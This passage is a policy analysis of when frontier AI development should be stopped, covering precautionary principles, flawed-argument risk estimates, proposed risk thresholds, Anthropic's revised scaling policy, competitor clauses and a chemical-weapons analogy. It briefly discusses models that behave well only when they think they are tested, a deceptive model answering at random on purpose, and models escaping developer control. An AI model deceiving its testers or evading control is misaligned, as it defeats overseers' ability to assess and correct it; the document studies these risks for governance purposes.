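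This argument favours pausing before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can still publish them later but can never take them back. But waiting is not fully reversible either. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. A patient who dies during a pause cannot benefit when it ends. Any estimate of the harm from delay has to include such losses, even if the company can resume work the next day.

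### Serious versions of the precautionary principle

Many environmental agreements deal with unknown probabilities through the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They wanted precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity.

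Sunstein, in *Paralyzing Principle*, objects that strong precaution would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". Sunstein (2003) gives nuclear power and drug regulation as examples. Closing nuclear plants prevents nuclear accidents, but people may burn more coal instead. Strict drug testing keeps dangerous medicines off the market but also delays good ones. A ban on an AI model also carries risks, so a rule that forbids every risky step would forbid the ban.

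One response is to limit the principle to cases where caution costs little. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. By itself, maximin is too cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it selects the first, even if the chance of the better result is 99% in both cases. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold:

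1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Mirror bacteria meet these conditions well, because nobody could estimate the danger and the benefits were small. But anyone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases does not think its benefits are small, so Gardiner's rule gives them no reason to stop, however frightening the worst case is.

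In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that several other rules would give the same answer, so these cases reveal little about what to do in hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule. These are fair criticisms of a general theory, but the four conditions could still help a regulator separate clear cases from ones that need a closer comparison of harms and benefits.

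Steel answers Sunstein with his own version of the principle. Each use of it combines a level of evidence, a type of harm and a precaution. Steel first chooses a safety target, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle does not also rule out the precaution. For example, "ban any model that could possibly contribute to a pandemic" fails, because banning a model used for vaccine research could also possibly contribute to a pandemic. A ban on models that testers have shown to substantially help someone make a pandemic pathogen could pass, unless similar evidence showed that the ban would be as dangerous.

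Steel calls this requirement consistency. He adds a second, efficiency, which means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that meet the first. A categorical stop is therefore justified only where less burdensome measures fall short. If keeping the weights private would meet the safety target, a regulator should not ban the model. Steel also warns against comparing options in a way that lets uncertainty delay action indefinitely, so a company could not keep postponing a ban by proposing more studies of a less burdensome measure.

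Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, but in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) he supports precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a very large loss matters, even when it is unlikely. Politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. The first two reasons are about human failings, so they support using the break-even rule more carefully rather than replacing it.

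*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues for a different basis for the principle: bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when their probabilities are known. On this view, some caution should remain however good the estimates become, whereas a good estimate would remove the need for caution if unknown probabilities were the only reason for it. Under the break-even rule, doubling the weight of harm would lower a 1% threshold to about 0.5%.

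### When the calculation may be wrong

A company could try to settle the matter by calculating that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a figure is less reassuring than it looks. It gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full chance is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

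Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe with a flawed argument is then one in a million, which makes the overall chance about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and his co-authors consider this example optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

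Their test case was particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. One influential analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. But the analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

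The safety argument did have a flaw, which none of the collider's reviewers had noticed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. The physicists had reached the right conclusion, but the collider had relied on a faulty argument for those five years.

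Physicists made a stronger case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main fear was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three arguments, and one mistake would not invalidate them all. First, they argued that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both arguments failed, a black hole that could grow quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

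Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would still have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. The collider went ahead, and no disaster followed.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low. Fouchier's estimate for the bird flu laboratory has the same problem.

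The same formula applies to an AI safety case. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year, but reviewers see a 1% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the developer's figure. A second, independent safety case of equal reliability would lower the total to about 6 in a million. Repeating the original tests would help much less. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two take turns criticising each other's work.

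Critics object that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. The chance that an argument is flawed also lowers very high estimates, so someone who is 99% sure that an AI system will cause a catastrophe should usually be less certain.

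### Who has to prove safety?

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence of safety inadequate, and each time the company had to apply again. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A 1962 law required companies to show that any new drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

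When nobody can prove either safety or danger, the side with the burden of proof loses. Requiring a company to prove its product safe also gives it a reason to investigate dangers it may prefer not to know about if it can sell until someone else proves harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the burden as proof up to a stated standard, which need not be absolute certainty. It also mentions a proposal to share the burden, in which opponents would first provide some evidence of a serious danger and the company would then have to supply information about its product. This would suit AI, because outsiders can describe a plausible threat but usually only the developer has the model and its test results.

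Koessler and colleagues give the aviation and British nuclear limits in the table.

| Field | Who must show safety | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The manufacturer, before sale | No general limit on harm; the FDA weighs each drug's risks against its benefits |
| US civil aviation | The manufacturer, before certification | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
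| UK nuclear power | The operator, before and during operation | For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death from a plant above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable |
| US nuclear power | The operator, before and during operation | As a goal, an accident adds no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death |

Drug regulators use numbers to judge whether a drug works. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial. The FDA has traditionally asked for two successful trials, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 1,600.

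The aviation limit came from accident records. Regulators found about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed about a tenth of these accidents to faults in aircraft systems, or about one per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 faults that could cause a catastrophe, so they divided this rate by 100 to get a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each fault. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and collecting one would require letting catastrophes happen. American nuclear regulators use their risk limits mostly to decide which safety measures to require, and Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

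A strict limit does not help much if the manufacturer's reasoning is wrong and nobody else checks it properly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in the flight controls, and the US aviation regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's employees.

Most AI developers have no legal duty to prove that their models are safe, and most don't state how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's framework at 0% for giving a fully numerical risk tolerance, because the framework quantifies severe harm only loosely and gives no probabilities. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) would require developers to demonstrate that their models are safe, and governments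 to set the levels of harm those models must stay below. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### Thresholds proposed for AI

Raman and her co-authors work at the University of California, Berkeley. They propose thresholds for eight types of risk, including cyberattacks, discrimination and models that deceive their testers. Their most detailed numbers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

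- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100;
- brings a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, if that is a gain of at least 10 points.

These figures come from existing company limits and a margin of safety, not from a calculation of acceptable harm. Anthropic had set its warning level at a 25-point gain in accuracy and its red line at help that brought a non-expert up to expert level. Raman and colleagues lowered the threshold for intolerable risk to roughly the warning level. They wanted the margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. For the same reason, they would ignore a model's safeguards when applying some of the thresholds. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds while evidence is scarce.

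The numbers at least make the idea testable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise to enforce consistently. But 25 points is far too high a threshold for an increase in the chance that a real attack succeeds. In the earlier invented example, with 20 attempts a year, a 25-point increase would mean five extra successful attacks a year, or 5,000 times the limit. A one-point increase would still produce 200 times the limit. The threshold makes more sense for scores in an exercise, though it may miss a lot there too. The doubling of success that the organisers of the 2025 laboratory trial had planned for would fall short of 25 points.

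The Berkeley proposal for deceptive models has a clearer basis. A model that cannot tell a test from real use should guess correctly about half the time. A model that scores 60% might behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it, so Raman and colleagues would treat that score as an intolerable risk unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned. About 200 examples would usually be enough to distinguish 60% from chance. But they have low confidence in the 60% threshold, since a deceptive model could answer at random on purpose.

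They do not present any of these thresholds as a complete stopping rule. They set the thresholds below the point of disaster to leave time to respond, and crossing some of them should lead to closer risk management instead of a halt. But they say that no benefit can justify accepting an intolerable risk, so the choice of threshold is very important, because benefits no longer count once a model has crossed it.

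In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive thresholds from expected harm. They propose a series of levels for hacking, the lowest of which uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack within a fixed computing budget at a rate distinguishable from zero. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had finished the attack. GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

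The proposed rule would trigger action only if the lower end of a statistical range for the attack's success rate is above zero. This was meant to prevent a decision based on one lucky attempt. But with the chosen method, the lower end is above zero after any success, so a single completed attack would trigger the rule. Regulators could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive rate, such as 1%.

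The expected-harm calculation also produces a target for safeguards. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They call this target illustrative, since many inputs are their own estimates. The $1 billion figure also comes from laws about single incidents, while their calculation adds up a year of attacks.

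For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm. They propose to measure the pace of AI progress, establish its usual trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. This is easier to audit, but it measures only whether progress has accelerated, not how dangerous the acceleration is.

### When to reopen a stop

A stop should last only as long as the reasons for it, so whoever imposes one should state in advance what evidence would change the decision. Regulators routinely do this for chemicals. When they lack human data on a substance, they often set the exposure limit at one hundredth of a dose that appeared acceptable in animals, then replace this default when better evidence arrives. The conditions in the superintelligence statement are much harder to apply because there is no test for whether either has been met.

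The break-even rule suggests that the conditions for lifting a stop should cover new evidence that lowers the chance that the risk is unmitigable, reduces the estimated harm or raises the expected benefit. If the stop is categorical because reviewers have rejected a kind of safeguard in principle, a developer would need to show that the general argument against it no longer holds, for example because removing such safeguards from published weights now costs as much as training a new model. Another version of the same safeguard should not be enough. The stop must also allow safe research that could produce this evidence, just as the biologists allowed work on separate mirror molecules.

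A review date keeps the decision from being forgotten, but what happens on that date matters more. If the stop lapses unless renewed, as emergency orders would under the FRONTIER Act, regulators have to prove the danger again each time. If it continues until lifted, the developer has to prove safety. The second rule suits irreversible harms, where a missed deadline could be disastrous. Under that rule, regulators should have to publish a reasoned decision at each review, or they could keep a ban in place by doing nothing.

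*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies with an interest in releasing a model should not be the only judges of its safety, and that plans for a model near an intolerable threshold "need to include saying no". Nor, in the paper's view, are industry groups clearly independent if the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. Conversely, an agency or campaign group that built its reputation on a ban may be reluctant to end it. A good review body would not depend on either side for money and would have full access to the developer's evidence.

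A stop can end for good reasons, even after decades. The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months, once Boeing had changed its software and the regulator had set new training for pilots. The stop on thalidomide lasted more than 35 years, until the FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy that doctors had found it treated well. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

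## Should a stop depend on what competitors do?

When the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, no rival manufacturer could sell it there either. But if an AI developer gives up a dangerous capability, a competitor may still build it with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as its main reason for withdrawing a promise to pause. OpenAI and Google also let some of their requirements depend on other companies' models.

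### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models' capabilities required safeguards it did not yet have.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Their example is a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Under the looser second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then admit how large the overall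 risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they did not show that it was high either, so Anthropic had little evidence to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the policy would require for more capable models. For example, RAND describes the highest security level it defines, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

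The last reason matters most for unmitigable risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to halt indefinitely if it needed a safeguard that nobody could build, which in practice is a categorical stop. Anthropic saw that this might happen and changed the policy before any model triggered that requirement. It rejected the alternative of defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

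### What the current version requires

Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps the structure of version 3.0. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

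The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a leading government or the developer's own staff, including its chief executive, could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, and improve its tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards. It says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

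Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
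| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Protection at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it catches up |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix does not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. In that case, the policy lets Anthropic either continue or stop. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks that is right.

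These conditions may already matter. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has. The threshold is met when AI progress runs at twice its normal speed and automation is a plausible cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed it.

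Even so, Appendix A probably does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else was close. It would also find it hard to get strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards without some way to inspect them. Zinner reports that the company was still working out what meeting the threshold implies.

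Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is small, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

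This procedure requires Anthropic to state the absolute risk as well as the comparison, which makes it harder to use the comparison to hide a high risk. But it would also let Anthropic announce that the risk is unacceptably high and continue anyway, which HSE would not normally allow a workplace to do.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements for a type of danger if another company releases a system with High or Critical capability of that type and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

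OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's current policy because it applies only after a competitor has acted. It requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than that competitor's, but this is a weak limit if the competitor has hardly any.

When Google's staff make ordinary decisions about how well to protect a model's weights, they may consider what other models already offer. Stealing a model gains a thief little if an equally capable one is easier to get. OpenAI reasoned in a similar way when it published gpt-oss.

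Each such release also raises the level of what is "already available", so the next developer compares its model with a higher baseline. Small steps could add up to a very dangerous level, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss.

### A race between two developers

Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends on how the risks from different models combine. Suppose two developers, Careful and Careless, have equally capable models. With the best safeguards each is willing to use, Careful's model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and Careless's has a 10% chance. Both of these hypothetical risks are far higher than society would accept.

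The disaster could happen in two ways. A single group of attackers could get help from whichever model is worst guarded, or either model could escape its developer's control, independently of the other.

| Who goes ahead | Attackers use the worst-guarded model | Each model adds its own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10% | 14.5% |
| Only Careless | 10% | 10% |
| Only Careful | 5% | 5% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

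If attackers choose the easier model, Careful achieves nothing by stopping, and its customers lose a useful product. Anthropic's argument is most convincing in this case, which fits many kinds of misuse. But the argument holds only if Careless already has an equally capable model. If Careful reaches that capability first, attackers have no alternative, and Careful is responsible for the whole 5%.

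If each model adds its own risk, Careful lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points, or almost a third, by stopping. Loss of control fits this pattern better than misuse, and so does theft by a government that wants the most advanced model it can get, since every company that holds one is another target. Both dangers grow as AI takes over AI research, the area where Anthropic makes the fewest promises about what it will achieve alone.

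Anthropic could reply that a stop has side effects. Careful's customers and best researchers might move to Careless, which could then go faster and take more risks. In the second column, this would cancel the gain from stopping only if Careless's risk rose from 10% to 14.5%. If Careful stayed in the race, its safety research might also help Careless, but it would have to cut Careless's risk from 10% to about 5.3% to make up for the danger of Careful's own model. Effects that large are possible, but Anthropic's policy estimates neither.

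The policy also defines marginal risk by comparison with risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Careful and Careless could each treat the other's model as unavoidable, even though they could avoid both risks by stopping together. The problem gets worse with more developers. If ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total is about 9.6%. Each developer could truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

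### Would anyone follow?

A stop is worth more if others might copy it. If there were a 20% chance that Careless would stop once Careful did, Careful's stop would reduce the expected total to 8% in either column, even where attackers would otherwise switch models.

History partly supports this hope. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention that both countries signed three years later. But the Soviet government then secretly expanded its own programme in violation of the treaty.

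Anthropic's general strategy also assumes that competitors respond to what it does. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In its February announcement, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. These claims are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody would respond to a pause. However, pausing is a far greater sacrifice than publishing a policy document, so companies that adopted similar frameworks might still not pause.

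Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic builds more powerful models so that it can lead on safety, it also encourages its competitors to build more powerful models.

### Was it right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not the Centre, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They still expect it to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they say a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to act. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. They also value the risk reports, which cover models Anthropic uses internally as well as those it sells.

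Williams and Freund say Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last. But Anthropic could also have kept the promise for dangers where stopping on its own would lower the total risk, such as loss of control, and dropped it only where attackers would switch to another model. Williams and Freund also suggest some firmer commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety work and board approval before it deploys very capable models. They add that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation.

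In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher, though he too thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before a model forced it. He argues that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for or support Anthropic, and that some employees had dismissed critics who doubted the promise. One of those employees, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Another, Drake Thomas, conceded after the change that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments look firmer than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

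Mowshowitz also points out that the 2024 version of the exception let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went first and Anthropic would add little risk, whereas the exception now lets Anthropic cross a threshold first. He fears that worse companies will become an excuse for going ahead almost regardless of the danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the decision by saying that stopping the company's model training "wouldn't actually help anyone". The two-developer example supports Kaplan's view for some kinds of misuse and Mowshowitz's for most other dangers.

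In November the criticism spread well beyond people who follow AI policy. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the dropped promise. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The criticism about the promise is correct, but we can't judge from the number of signatures whether the world would be safer if Anthropic had stopped.

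Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic showed that it could slow down alone. Lotz reports that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei had said in October that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months.

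So competition does not rule out short delays. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so seriously set it back. Losing six weeks is a real setback in this industry. But a developer facing an unmitigable risk would have to stop without knowing when it could resume, and would fall further behind every month. Anthropic's policy also did not require the November delay, so outsiders cannot count on another one.

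### How governments gave up the right to retaliate

Governments once made their restraint on chemical weapons depend on what their enemies did. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries attached reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons. They agreed to follow the ban only towards other members, and only until an enemy used such weapons first. When the United States joined in 1975, it also kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

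Countries kept stockpiles of chemical weapons so that they could retaliate, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up the largest. Fear of retaliation probably helped to keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but it did not protect countries that could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both had joined the Geneva Protocol.

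Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept its wider ban "under any circumstances". They may not attach reservations to the treaty's articles, so an enemy's violation does not release them. A country can withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 90 days' notice and state its reasons.

Several changes made this possible. Chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, since modern troops had masks and protective suits, and the most powerful countries could deter attacks in other ways. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s showed what might happen if the weapons spread. Chemical companies helped design inspections they could accept. The Cold War was also ending. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory short-notice inspections, and in 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop producing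 chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The following year, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up its right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty took effect.

Inspection replaced the right to retaliate as a safeguard against rivals' chemical weapons. A government no longer had to match a rival's suspected stockpile if inspectors could watch the rival destroy it. The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members could ask for help if someone attacked them with chemical weapons, and countries that stayed out faced limits on trade in chemicals.

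The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 with 87 members. The United States had ratified it a few days earlier, but Russia, which had the largest stockpile, did not do so until November. Governments were willing to stop before their main rival had formally joined because they could check its compliance once it joined, and because they hardly needed the weapons they were giving up.

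### The call for similar tools in AI

AI developers would be giving up far more, so they would need at least as much assurance about one another. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help provide that assurance by supporting an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories accept that one company cannot solve the problem alone, but treat it as something governments can change.

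*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that companies first admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then agree on a pace for AI development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced technology. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

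A hotline lets governments warn each other, but it does not show them what each other's companies are training. Evaluators inside companies are more like the chemical inspectors, if they report to someone other than the company and competitors, including Chinese ones, admit them too. Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors would also have to learn what was running in them, and better training methods reduce the amount of hardware there is to detect. If inspections could overcome these problems, they would supply the evidence about competitors that Appendix A requires. Anthropic's promise to delay until its safeguards matched those of careful competitors could then take effect.
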